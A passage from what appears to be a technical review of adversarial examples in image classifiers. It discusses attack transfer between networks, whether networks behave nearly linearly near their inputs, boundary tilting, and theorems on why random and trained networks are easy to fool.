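Perturbations of size about 0.14, computed without using any network, fooled fully connected networks roughly half the time. Convolutional networks were fooled less often by perturbations of similar size. The comparison is rough because Tramèr and colleagues' task had two classes and the other tasks had ten.

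The effects of regularisation and perturbation size are hard to separate in Szegedy and colleagues' figures, because the perturbations for the heavily regularised classifier were also larger. Demontis and colleagues compared surrogates at equal perturbation budgets and still found that stronger regularisation improved transfer. The size and direction of the perturbations therefore probably both contributed to the jump from about 3% to 48%.

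The type of attack also affects transfer, for a similar reason. A perturbation that stops just past the source model's decision boundary fails if the target's boundary is slightly further away. Tramèr and colleagues tried an attack that searches only within the linear region around each image. It fooled the source network on 93% of test images, but only 17% of these examples transferred to a second network. The transfer rate was 95% for a one-step attack that used the full perturbation budget.

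Researchers also count transfer differently. Tramèr and colleagues count only images that both models originally classified correctly and that fooled the source model after the attack. Papernot and colleagues count the target model's errors among all the perturbed images. If an attack fools the source on 40 images out of 100, and 20 of those also fool the target, the first method gives 50% and the second 20%, or slightly more if the target also errs on other images. Requiring a particular wrong label lowers the rate much further. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that attacks on large image networks often transferred when any error counted, but rarely made the target predict the label the attacker chose.

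Transfer rates can be low even when the perturbation budget is large. Charles and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.40 per pixel, yet the adversarial examples they made using SVMs affected neural networks little more than random perturbations did. The SVMs' regularisation, the way they handled ten classes and the networks' architecture could each have contributed. Repeating the experiment with strongly regularised logistic regression as the source model would show whether the failure is specific to SVMs.

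### Transfer between modern networks

MNIST results may not carry over to larger models. One explanation of transfer relies on different models having similar weights. Earlier work had tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Liu and colleagues report that it did not hold for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Recent studies mostly compare convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. These studies measure how much different networks have in common. Most of the direct evidence on linear surrogates comes from the older experiments.

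*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested seven attack methods on models for medical images. Attacks transferred between vision transformers with an average success rate of 91.1–93.4% for every pair of surrogate and target. Success rates varied more between convolutional networks and often depended on which model in a pair was the surrogate, and ResNet50 was the hardest to fool. The paper attributes this to differences in the features these networks learn, which fits Tramèr and colleagues' account.

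Attacks can also transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that adversarial patches, visible patterns placed in an image, fooled transformer classifiers between 40.04% and 99.97% of the time, even though they were designed to fool convolutional object detectors. A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so these rates are not comparable with those for small perturbations. The study also did not compare the patches with random ones, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from covering part of the image.

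*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared surrogates with and without adversarial training. Adversarially trained surrogates produced more damaging attacks, both within and across the two families tested, convolutional networks and transformers, and in both directions across them. When the surrogate and target had both undergone adversarial training, the target's accuracy fell to 9.02% if both were convolutional networks and 11.95% if both were transformers. Demontis and colleagues found a similar result for regularised surrogates. In both cases, a change that makes a model harder to attack directly also makes it a better source of attacks on other models.

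## Whether trained networks behave almost linearly near their inputs

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a well-known paper, opposes the second premise of the argument, that a network's best attack direction varies from input to input. It argues that networks are fragile because they are too linear. This linear explanation combines two claims. The local claim is that a network's scores stay close to their tangent plane over the whole length of a typical perturbation, so one gradient step is enough to fool the network. The shared claim is that networks trained on the same data resemble the linear classifier trained on that data, so one perturbation can work on many models and inputs.

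The local claim can be true when the shared claim is false. The two-unit network from the background section, |x₁ − x₂| − 0.5, is exactly linear within a distance of 0.707 from (1, 0) and from (0, 1), and its decision boundary is only 0.354 from each point. One gradient step from each point therefore gives the best attack on that point, but the two steps go in opposite directions, so no linear classifier could produce both.

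If the local claim is true, one-step attacks computed on the network itself give reliable estimates of its robustness. A perturbation computed on a linear surrogate may still fail, because only the shared claim implies that linear surrogates should work.

### The original evidence

The linear explanation is based on how engineers build networks. They design ReLU and maxout units to be linear over large ranges because this makes networks easier to train. They also try to keep most inputs to sigmoid units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve, on the nearly straight middle part. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* therefore predicts that attacks that are designed for linear models and need little computation should also damage networks.

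The main experimental support for near-linearity is the success of FGSM, a one-step attack. It fooled a maxout network on 89.4% of MNIST images by changing each pixel by at most 0.25. On CIFAR-10, it fooled a convolutional maxout network on 87.15% of images with a maximum change of 0.1, on pixel values rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. However, one-step attacks do not always work this well. Papernot and colleagues had a much lower success rate against their own MNIST network.

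A high FGSM success rate is also weak evidence that networks are almost linear near their inputs, because the attack succeeds whenever the network misclassifies the final point. The loss may curve a great deal between the input and that point, and upward curvature makes a one-step attack stronger.

As a more direct test, the paper plots all ten class scores for one MNIST image of a 4 as the step in the FGSM direction grows. The scores form long, nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persist over a wide range of step sizes. This counts against a suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples might be scattered through the input space in tiny pockets, like rational numbers among the reals. The evidence is limited, though, because the plot covers only one direction from one image.

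"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether neural networks resemble a common linear classifier. It computed adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave those that fooled the network to a linear softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. If networks do resemble a common linear classifier, the softmax model should make the same mistakes as the maxout network.

| Second model | Predicts the maxout network's wrong class | The same, counting only images that fool both models |
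|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

The examples fooled the softmax model about 65% of the time and the RBF network about 29% (the first column divided by the second). When both models erred, they chose the same wrong class far more often than the 11% expected from a random choice among the nine wrong digits, and agreement was highest for the linear model.

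Some of this agreement probably comes from the digits themselves, since a distorted 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0. The RBF network's predictions matched the softmax model's 53.6% of the time, about as often as they matched the maxout network's. The paper interprets this as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear too, but similar-looking digits could produce the same figure. The softmax model matched the maxout network 30 percentage points more often than the RBF network did. That gap is harder to explain by similar-looking digits, and it is the best evidence in the paper that maxout networks share something with linear classifiers.

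The experiment measures transfer from a network to a linear model. Charles and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations transferred much better in this direction than from a linear model to a network, so a network can share some weaknesses with a linear classifier and still not be easily fooled by perturbations made for that classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* acknowledges that its hypothesis does not explain all the errors that transfer between models.

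Attacks designed for one network can also fool others. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes an ensemble that averaged the predictions of twelve maxout networks trained from different random starting points. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on attacks designed against the whole ensemble and 87.9% on attacks designed against just one member. The networks had the same architecture and training data, so this result shows that their attack directions are stable across training runs, but not that the directions are linear.

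### Making the surrogate more linear

If attacks transfer between networks because the networks share a linear component, attacks crafted on a more linear network should transfer better. Guo, Li and Chen tested this in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020), using VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They removed every ReLU from the network's last two blocks of layers, which made that part purely linear. This reduced the network's accuracy, so they trained it further and measured transfer at each stage.

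They also tried linear backpropagation, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The attacker computes the scores as usual but ignores the later ReLUs when computing the gradient. For the network with two hidden layers described earlier, the true gradient is A₃D₂A₂D₁A₁, where D₁ and D₂ record which units are active. Linear backpropagation through the second hidden layer drops D₂ and uses A₃A₂D₁A₁. The result still depends on the input through D₁, but less than the true gradient does.

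The table shows how often the attacks with a max-norm budget of 0.03 succeeded against VGG-19 itself and against a wide ResNet, a convolutional network with a different design.

| Source of the gradient | One step, VGG-19 | One step, wide ResNet | Many steps, wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 66.68% | 39.52% | 64.32% |
| Late ReLUs removed, no further training | 45.00% | 28.70% | 76.70% |
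| Late ReLUs removed, best stage of further training | 82.28% | 55.38% | 91.36% |
| Linear backpropagation | 92.50% | 55.64% | 91.60% |

Results for two other target networks were similar. On ImageNet, linear backpropagation through a ResNet-50 raised the average success rate of a multi-step attack on five other networks from 22.18% to 46.24% with the same budget.

This is good evidence that part of what networks share is more linear than the networks themselves, but it does not show that a fully linear surrogate would do best. Removing the ReLUs without further training made one-step transfer worse. Guo and colleagues report that skipping more ReLUs does not always help, because a surrogate that predicts badly has gradients unlike the target's. They describe the hypothesis as "partially verified".

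The same experiment is evidence against the local claim. On the original VGG-19, one gradient step succeeded 66.68% of the time, while many small steps with the same budget succeeded 99.96% of the time. On a two-class linear model, the two rates would be equal. Having ten classes could explain some of the gap, because the easiest wrong class to reach may change between steps, but 33 points is a large difference.

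Linear backpropagation also beat the true gradient by 26 points in a one-step attack on VGG-19 itself. If the network's scores were nearly linear across the perturbation budget, the true gradient would be close to the best direction, leaving little room for improvement. The true gradient depends on which units are active at the starting image, and many of them probably switch during a full step. A gradient that ignores which units in later layers are active appears to give a better direction for the full step.

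### Class averages and boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin accept that linear classifiers can be fragile but doubt that deep networks are fragile for the same reason. They point out that the perturbations that fool a linear model on MNIST 3s and 7s are easy to see and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. The perturbation that FGSM computed for GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, is invisible to people and looks like noise when enlarged. They conclude that the behaviour of linear models on MNIST does little to explain that of deep networks.

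The comparison changes both the model and the dataset, so the effect of each cannot be separated. Szegedy and colleagues also attacked their MNIST models directly. They needed perturbations of almost the same size for the weakly regularised linear classifier and one of the networks, but much larger ones for the heavily regularised linear classifier. On this dataset, regularisation therefore affected perturbation size more than the choice between a linear model and a network did.

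Tanay and Griffin propose an explanation for this called boundary tilting. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A decision boundary that tilts far in a direction where the data barely vary can pass close to the data and still separate the classes correctly.

Suppose the first feature is 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, and the second is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in both classes. The classifier f(x) = x₁ labels everything correctly, and every input is at distance 1 from its boundary. The classifier f(x) = x₁ + 10x₂ is practically as accurate, because the second term typically changes the output by only about 0.01. But a typical input is only about 0.1 from its boundary, and the best attack on a typical positive input is about (−0.01, −0.1), which mostly changes a feature that carries no information about the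 class.

Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by the angle between the weight vector and the line that joins the two class averages. In the example, this angle is 0 for the first classifier and about 84 degrees for the second. Their measure of how strong a classifier's adversarial examples are works as follows:

1. Reflect the average positive input across the decision boundary.
2. Measure how far the reflected point is from the average negative input, and divide by the distance between the average positive input and its reflection.
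3. Take the arctangent of the result.

The result is exactly the tilt angle when the boundary passes through the midpoint between the two class averages. At 0 degrees, an attack turns one class average into the other. Near 90 degrees, a tiny perturbation is enough to change the label.

They also work out how many labels change when the boundary tilts. For normally distributed data centred on the boundary, let r be the standard deviation in the low-variance direction divided by the standard deviation in the original direction. Tilting the boundary from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂ changes the labels of a share

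(1/π) × (arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁))

of the inputs. With r = 0.001, tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels, yet it reduces the typical distance to the boundary to about 16% of its earlier value. Test accuracy therefore reveals almost nothing about the tilt.

Boundary tilting does not require nonlinearity, since the boundaries in the analysis are flat. It may help explain the uneven transfer rates in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments. A heavily regularised classifier stays close to the class averages, a weakness that Tramèr and colleagues showed many models share. A weakly regularised one may tilt in whatever low-variance direction fits the noise in its training data, and there is no particular reason to expect a network to tilt the same way.

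### Counting linear pieces

A ReLU network is exactly linear inside each region, so one way to test the local claim is to count how many regions an attack crosses. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed an exact method for this:

1. Draw the straight line from an image to its perturbed version.
2. For each unit in the first layer, find where its weighted sum crosses zero. The sum changes at a constant rate along the line, so a unit that goes from −1 to 3 crosses zero a quarter of the way along.
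3. Cut the line at all of these points. Within each piece, the first layer is linear, so the same calculation works for the next layer.
4. Repeat for every layer. The network is linear on each of the final pieces.

They applied the method to images that FGSM had changed enough to fool the network. If the local claim were exactly true, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. Instead, the lines between them crossed many pieces. Attack directions also tended to cross more pieces than random directions. On one of the two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), the median ratio of pieces crossed in the attack direction to pieces crossed in the random one was 1.36 for normally trained networks. But for about a quarter of the images, the attack direction crossed no more pieces than the random one.

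Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that this falsifies the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation. The finding does rule out exact linearity, but the number of linear pieces is a poor measure of how far a function departs from a straight line. A function with 100 pieces can be much closer to linear than a function with two. Suppose the first function's slope alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 over 100 equal pieces. It rises by 1 over a distance of 1, and the tangent from its first piece predicts a rise of 0.9. If the second function has two equal pieces with slopes of 1 and −1, it ends at the value where it started, although the tangent from its first piece predicts a rise of 1 over the same distance.

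To address this problem, Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on every piece along the attack, weighting longer pieces more heavily. The average difference was more than 250% of the original gradient. Reversing a gradient without changing its length produces a difference of 200%, so a difference of 250% requires the new gradient to be at least one and a half times as long as the original.

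This result is a more serious problem for the local claim than the count is, but its meaning depends on whether the 250% refers to the gradient of the loss or of the network's scores. The paper describes the gradient at the original image as the one FGSM uses, which is normally the loss gradient. That gradient can grow enormously even in a perfectly linear classifier, because it is close to zero when the classifier is confident and correct. In the earlier 784-pixel example, where the attack lowers the score from 5 to −2.84, the same measure would average about 5,400% for the loss, although the score is exactly linear. A 250% figure for the loss would therefore not show that the network's scores are nonlinear. If the figure refers to the scores, as the paper's discussion of the network's output suggests, it is strong evidence against the local claim for these networks. A few images with very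 small starting gradients can also raise the average, so a median would be more informative.

### Linearity at the scale of an attack

How linear a network appears depends on how far the input moves. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish three scales. A ReLU network is exactly linear at the smallest scale, where no unit switches on or off, and highly nonlinear at the largest. The intermediate scale, which they call mesoscopic, matters for attacks because it covers the typical distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example.

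They use near-linearity at this scale to choose better targets. On a dataset with 1,000 classes, running a strong attack towards every wrong class would take too long. AutoAttack, a widely used combination of attacks, aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. In a linear model, these are not necessarily the nearest classes. The 2-norm distance to the boundary with a wrong class is

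(score of the current class − score of the wrong class) / ‖difference between the two gradients‖₂.

Suppose one wrong class trails by 2 and the gradient difference has length 4, while another trails by 3 and the difference has length 10. Dividing the gap by the length puts the first boundary 0.5 away and the second 0.3 away, so the second class is the better target despite its lower score. MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting) computes this ratio for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes and runs an iterative attack targeting the nine with the smallest ratios.

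On nine robustly trained networks, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and measured robust accuracy was 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower with MALT than with AutoAttack. MALT was also about five times as fast on ImageNet. In one ImageNet case where only MALT succeeded, the class it reached had the 52nd-highest score.

These results support near-linearity only indirectly. MALT needs the gradients at the starting image only to rank the classes roughly correctly, not to predict their scores. The gain in success rate was also small. On a typical ImageNet model, the largest improvement was 0.06 percentage points, or three images out of 5,000, so most of the benefit was speed.

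Melamed and colleagues also measured linearity directly. They moved each image in 100 equal steps, either in a random direction or along the network's gradient (the attack direction), and divided the change in the gradient by its initial length. The gradient hardly changed in random directions. Along the attack direction, each step changed it very little, but the small changes added up to a larger one.

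The small change per step is not enough to establish the local claim, because small changes can add up. If a gradient of constant length turns by one degree at each step, it changes by only 1.7% per step but by 153% over 100 steps. The total change is what matters for a one-step attack. Melamed and colleagues found that the average total was nearly the same for a CIFAR-100 network with 3,072 inputs as for an ImageNet network with 150,528. They take this as a sign of near-linearity, but their definition requires the relative change to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, and here it stayed nearly the same. The two networks also differed in architecture and budget.

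Melamed and colleagues also compared each network's scores along an attack with the straight lines predicted from its gradients at the start of the attack. The two were close for the images shown in the paper. The scores looked less straight for an image on which AutoAttack had failed to fool the network, and the researchers suggest that networks may be less linear in the directions that lead to such hard-to-find adversarial examples. If so, the linear approximation is least reliable for the images on which a weak attack is most likely to overstate robustness.

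All the networks in these measurements were robustly trained. This may explain much of the disagreement with Sotoudeh and Thakur, whose tests included ordinary networks.

### Boundaries in many directions

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used 100 test images to measure the shape of the decision boundary in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. They also tested random combinations of these directions.

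The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, and in most combinations it stayed close to the distances along the individual directions. They excluded boundary points outside the valid range of pixel values, which left at least 40% of the sampled combinations for the ordinary network. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions, as the linear explanation predicts, rather than isolated pockets.

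However, the same result is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the local claim. In a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest attack is parallel to the weight vector, and any perturbation perpendicular to that leaves the score unchanged, so the search would end after one direction. With ten classes, an image has nine flat boundaries around it, and the search would end after at most nine directions if it always found the shortest perturbation and pixel values had no limits. The networks had 50 such directions. Part of the difference could come from imperfect searches, but the simplest explanation is that the boundaries are curved.

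The curvature measurements, made at boundary points for 50 images, support this explanation. At every point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It was notably more curved within the space of the attack directions than within spaces of random directions. This agrees with Sotoudeh and Thakur's counts and with Melamed and colleagues' gradient measurements, although the three studies measured different properties. A linearity test that uses only random directions would make a network look more linear than it is in the directions an attacker uses.

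### Robust training makes networks more linear

Several studies have found that robust training makes networks more linear, which is the opposite of what we would expect if too much linearity caused fragility. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary networks over the same distance. They tested networks trained on PGD examples and networks trained with DiffAI, which uses guaranteed bounds on the network's output over the whole budget, and the effect was stronger for DiffAI. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattened the decision boundary and moved it further from the images. Both properties depended much more on the training method than on the architecture or test accuracy.

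*On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Lai, Dong and Jin, 2023) credits Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with the similar, earlier observation that adversarial training makes networks behave more linearly, and notes that this appears to contradict the linear explanation. Training for linearity also seems to make classifiers more robust, a finding Melamed and colleagues attribute to three studies, including one by Qin and colleagues (2019) on local linearisation. These results are stronger evidence of a causal link than the counts of pieces, since Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness reduces the number of pieces, or a third factor causes both.

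The apparent contradiction comes from treating linearity as a single quantity. Two networks can both be perfectly linear within their budgets and still differ greatly in robustness, as the two 784-pixel linear classifiers compared earlier did in the max norm. Robustness depends on how large the gradient is relative to the score, as well as how much the gradient changes.

Flattening a network's loss can help because upward curvature lets an attack do extra damage. But downward curvature limits the damage, so a network with less curvature is not necessarily more robust.

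Nonlinearity can protect a classifier even when the classifier is linear near each input. The thresholding classifier in Schmidt and colleagues' Bernoulli model has a gradient of zero near each input and is nonlinear only over distances long enough for a feature to change sign. A robust network may likewise need nonlinearity to give distant inputs different gradients, while remaining nearly linear within the perturbation budget around each one.

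Robust training therefore makes one-step attacks a better approximation to the worst case near a given input, provided that the network is close to linear across the whole perturbation budget. These studies don't establish whether it also makes the best attack direction the same for every input, because none of them compared a robust network's gradients at different images.

### Explanations that do not depend on linearity

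Recent work has also proposed causes of fragility that could apply to both linear and nonlinear models. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They estimated how many independent directions this set extends in by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. By the same measure, natural images of one class vary in only about 10 directions. A set that extends in almost every direction fills much of the input space, so any image is likely to be close to it.

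Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had confident regions with fewer dimensions, although even the most robust ones had about 250. The comparison does not show which property causes the other. It also cannot settle the dispute about linearity, because the positive region of a linear classifier is a half-space, which has as many dimensions as the input space.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that both linear and nonlinear classifiers can be overconfident on images of pure random noise. A maxout network trained on MNIST assigned some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases. A linear softmax classifier did so in 59.8% of cases and an RBF network in none. The paper attributes this overconfidence to linear behaviour, since a linear model's scores become more extreme as inputs move away from the data. But these images are far from any digit, so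 the result is only weak evidence about linearity within a small perturbation budget.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that researchers still don't agree on the fundamental mechanism behind adversarial examples. They propose that it is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Small changes to many features can then add up through these overlaps. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a full-size image network, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, so it is still unknown whether reducing superposition would make such a network more robust.

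## What has been proved about random and trained networks

Measurements of how linear trained networks are near their inputs have given conflicting results, but mathematicians can prove the answer for some simpler networks. They have studied networks with random weights, as most networks have before training, and networks with one hidden layer trained by gradient methods on certain kinds of data. Small perturbations fool both kinds, and the proofs also show how closely the attack directions resemble those of a linear classifier.

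### Why a random network is easy to fool

For a linear classifier w·x with random weights, the distance from an input x to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖₂. This equals ‖x‖₂ times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between w and x. In d dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed input, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. If the features have a typical size of 1, ‖x‖₂ is about √d, so the boundary is about 1 away regardless of d. With 784 features, ‖x‖₂ is about 28, and a perturbation of about 4% of that length is typically enough to change the label.

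Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove that a random network with one hidden layer is about as fragile. With ReLU units, the network is

f(x) = (1/√k) × Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x).

Each of the k units has random weights wⱼ with a 2-norm of about 1, and an output sign aⱼ that is +1 or −1 at random. The proof has three steps:

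1. The output is small. Each wⱼ·x is a normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 1. The random signs make the k terms largely cancel, so their sum grows only as √k, and dividing by √k leaves a typical output of about 0.7.
2. The gradient is not small. It equals 1/√k times the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the active units, which are about half of the total. The squared lengths of these vectors add up to about k/2, while the random signs make the cross terms cancel. The gradient's length is therefore also about 0.7.
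3. The gradient barely changes over the distance needed. Dividing the output by the gradient's length gives a distance of about 1. With 784 features, a step of length 1 turns the input by about 1/28 of a radian. A random unit switches on or off with a probability equal to this angle divided by π, or 1.1%, which changes the gradient by about 15% of its length. With 150,528 features, only 0.08% of the units switch and the gradient changes by about 4%.

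The percentages in step 3 apply to an attack step chosen in advance, but an attacker chooses it after seeing the weights. Most of the proof therefore deals with all possible attack steps at once. It bounds the change in the gradient on a fine grid of these steps, then shows that few units can switch between neighbouring grid points.

In experiments, Bubeck and colleagues attacked 100 random networks at 100 random inputs each. When the networks had more than 50 input features (d) and more than 50 hidden units (k), one gradient step of suitable length changed every label. This also held for networks with up to six hidden layers, although the deeper ones needed more features and units.

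These results support the local claim of the linear explanation for random networks. They also limit premise 4, because a one-step attack computed on such a network gives nearly the true distance to its boundary. They do not weaken premise 3. A step of length 1 chosen without knowing the weights typically changes the output by only 0.7/√d, which is 0.025 with 784 features. A random network and an unrelated random linear classifier can therefore both be almost linear near an input but share almost no attack direction. Any attack direction that trained models share must come from their training.

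### Depth, width and activation

Other theorems extend the result to deeper networks, other widths and other activation functions (the function that each unit applies to its weighted sum).

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first of these results in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* by showing that the gradient's length stays above a positive constant throughout a small ball around the input. Moving continuously against the gradient therefore lowers a positive score at no less than a fixed rate until it changes sign. The proof allows the gradient's direction to change along the way, so it supports iterative attacks but does not establish whether one step is enough.

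Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, prove that one step is enough at any fixed depth. They track the narrowest layer before each point in the network, because that layer limits how many dimensions the later layers receive. They also show that the result needs some limit on depth, because a random network with at least d³ hidden layers of suitable width gives nearly the same output for all inputs of the same length, with probability at least 0.9. Such a network has no adversarial examples only because it gives every input the same label.

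*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on width that had left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. The activation pattern at an input x depends on the first layer's weights only through their products with x, so the part of each weight vector perpendicular to x remains random even when the pattern is known. The proof uses this to show that the gradient is close to a random vector perpendicular to x. Montanari and Wu prove near-linearity along the gradient but not in every direction, so their result guarantees that a gradient step changes the label, but not that it is the shortest perturbation that does.

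| Theorem | Hidden layers | Width | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number | Each layer much narrower than the one before | ReLU | Many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat more than d | ReLU or smooth | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number | Wide range, such as widths that are powers of one another | ReLU | One step |
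| Montanari and Wu | One or more | Any width that grows with d | Almost any continuous function | One step |

The scale of the input can matter too. Montanari and Wu give the example of units that output max(0, z − 1). If the input's norm is far below √d, every weighted sum is close to zero and every unit outputs zero, so a small perturbation doesn't change the network's output.

The theorems describe what happens as networks grow, and some of the proofs require enormous networks. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the input and every hidden layer have at least (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. Even if C were 1, a network with one hidden layer would need more than 10⁷⁰⁰ input features. The evidence for networks of ordinary size comes from experiments such as those of Bubeck and colleagues.

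*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves two theorems about convolutional networks. The first is that random convolutional ReLU networks have adversarial examples at any constant depth and any width. The second covers S-shaped activations, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and requires only the first layer to be a random convolution. The later layers can be anything, as long as they are independent of the first. Ordinary training breaks this condition because it adjusts all the layers together.

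The proof uses isoperimetry, the geometric fact that in many dimensions almost every point is close to the border of any set that fills a fair share of the space. As Montanari and Wu point out, such arguments explain why adversarial examples are common but not why they are easy to find. These arguments therefore don't show whether the network is nearly linear. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that a single gradient step is enough to find one, with a perturbation about as small as the one a random linear classifier needs. This result, however, requires constant depth and layers that do not widen too quickly.

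### One direction for every input

For random ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues note that the attacker can replace the gradient with the vector Σaⱼwⱼ, which does not depend on the input. This works because max(0, z) = ½z + ½|z|. Writing u for (1/√k)Σaⱼwⱼ, the network becomes

f(x) = ½ u·x + (1/(2√k)) × Σ aⱼ|wⱼ·x|.

The first part is a linear classifier, and on average it contributes as much to the size of the output as the second part. With many features and units, the gradient is about 45 degrees from u at every input, and the gradients at two perpendicular inputs are about 60 degrees apart. Premise 2 therefore holds, because the best direction varies between inputs, but an attacker can still use a fixed direction by moving about 1.4 times as far.

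Other activations can remove the shared direction. If every unit outputs |z|, the linear part disappears and f(−x) = f(x), so the gradient at −x is the negative of the gradient at x. A small fixed step that lowers the score at one of these inputs raises it at the other. Montanari and Wu's theorem covers this activation, so one gradient step computed separately at each input still succeeds. Such a network is a large random version of the two-unit network |x₁ − x₂| − 0.5, for which the local claim was true but the shared claim was false.

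Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, compute a one-step perturbation for each training input and give it that input's true label. They prove that, for a random ReLU network with one hidden layer, a linear classifier can separate the two classes of perturbation with high probability. Its weight vector is proportional to −Σaⱼwⱼ, the shared attack direction with its sign reversed.

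The theorem also covers very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, which researchers call lazy training. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves that such networks can generalise well and still be vulnerable to a single gradient step. This partly answers whether networks keep their nearly linear behaviour after training, a question Bartlett and colleagues left open. In networks in practical use, the weights often move much further from their starting values.

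To test a case the theorem does not cover, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With a very small learning rate (0.001), a linear classifier could fit the perturbations perfectly throughout the network's training, although it could not fit the images themselves. It also performed well on perturbations of test images, so it had not merely memorised the training set. With a learning rate of 0.1, the perturbations became less separable as training went on but were still easier to classify than the images.

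Part of this decline came from the loss function. Once a network is confident about its training images, the error signal at its last layer carries less information about the true label. When the perturbations were computed using softened output probabilities, they became easier to separate again.

Perturbations of an adversarially trained network were also more separable than those of an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because adversarially trained networks have higher training losses and therefore a stronger error signal. A more complicated possibility is that robust training makes attack directions more alike across images, but the linearity measurements did not test this.

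Separability is weaker than having one best attack direction. In the two-class case, it requires only that every perturbation, after reversing the sign for one class, is less than 90 degrees from a single fixed vector. An attack along that vector raises the loss at first, but it may need a much larger perturbation than an attack designed for the image. The result limits premise 3 without contradicting premise 2.

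### Why training can choose a fragile network

The theorems on fully trained networks cover networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with the logistic or exponential loss. Once gradient flow has made the training loss small enough, the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of the squared weights and constants while giving every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Solving this problem for a linear classifier without a constant maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, but in a network, keeping the weights small can bring the boundary closer to the training points.

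*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* illustrates the conflict with d training points, each of which has one feature equal to √d and the rest equal to zero. Half the points are positive and half negative. Two networks with one hidden unit per training point both score every point at exactly 1 or −1:

- The first gives unit j the weights 2xⱼ/d and the constant −1. Only one unit is active at each training point, and the others are well below their thresholds.
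- The second gives unit j the weights xⱼ/d and no constant. Only one unit has a positive output at each training point, but all the others are exactly at their thresholds, so a small perturbation can activate many at once.

With d = 784, the squared weights and constants sum to 1,572 in the first network and 785 in the second, so the second is the better solution to the training problem. The table compares both networks with the linear classifier whose weights are Σyⱼxⱼ/d. Each comparison starts from a positive training point, which has norm 28.

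| Classifier | Shortest distance to a score of zero | Distance along the linear classifier's best attack direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 1 | 1 |
| Network without constants | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| Network with constants of −1 | 14 | 392 |

Premise 3 holds strongly for the network with constants. The linear attack must move the input 14 times its own length, while an attack designed for the network needs to move it only half that length. For the network without constants, the linear attack works at a distance of 2. Both networks are nonlinear, so whether a linear attack transfers depends on which one training produces.

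### From training points to cluster averages

The paper's general theorem covers every stationary point of this problem, under the near-orthogonality conditions described earlier. The proof that one short vector changes every training label runs as follows:

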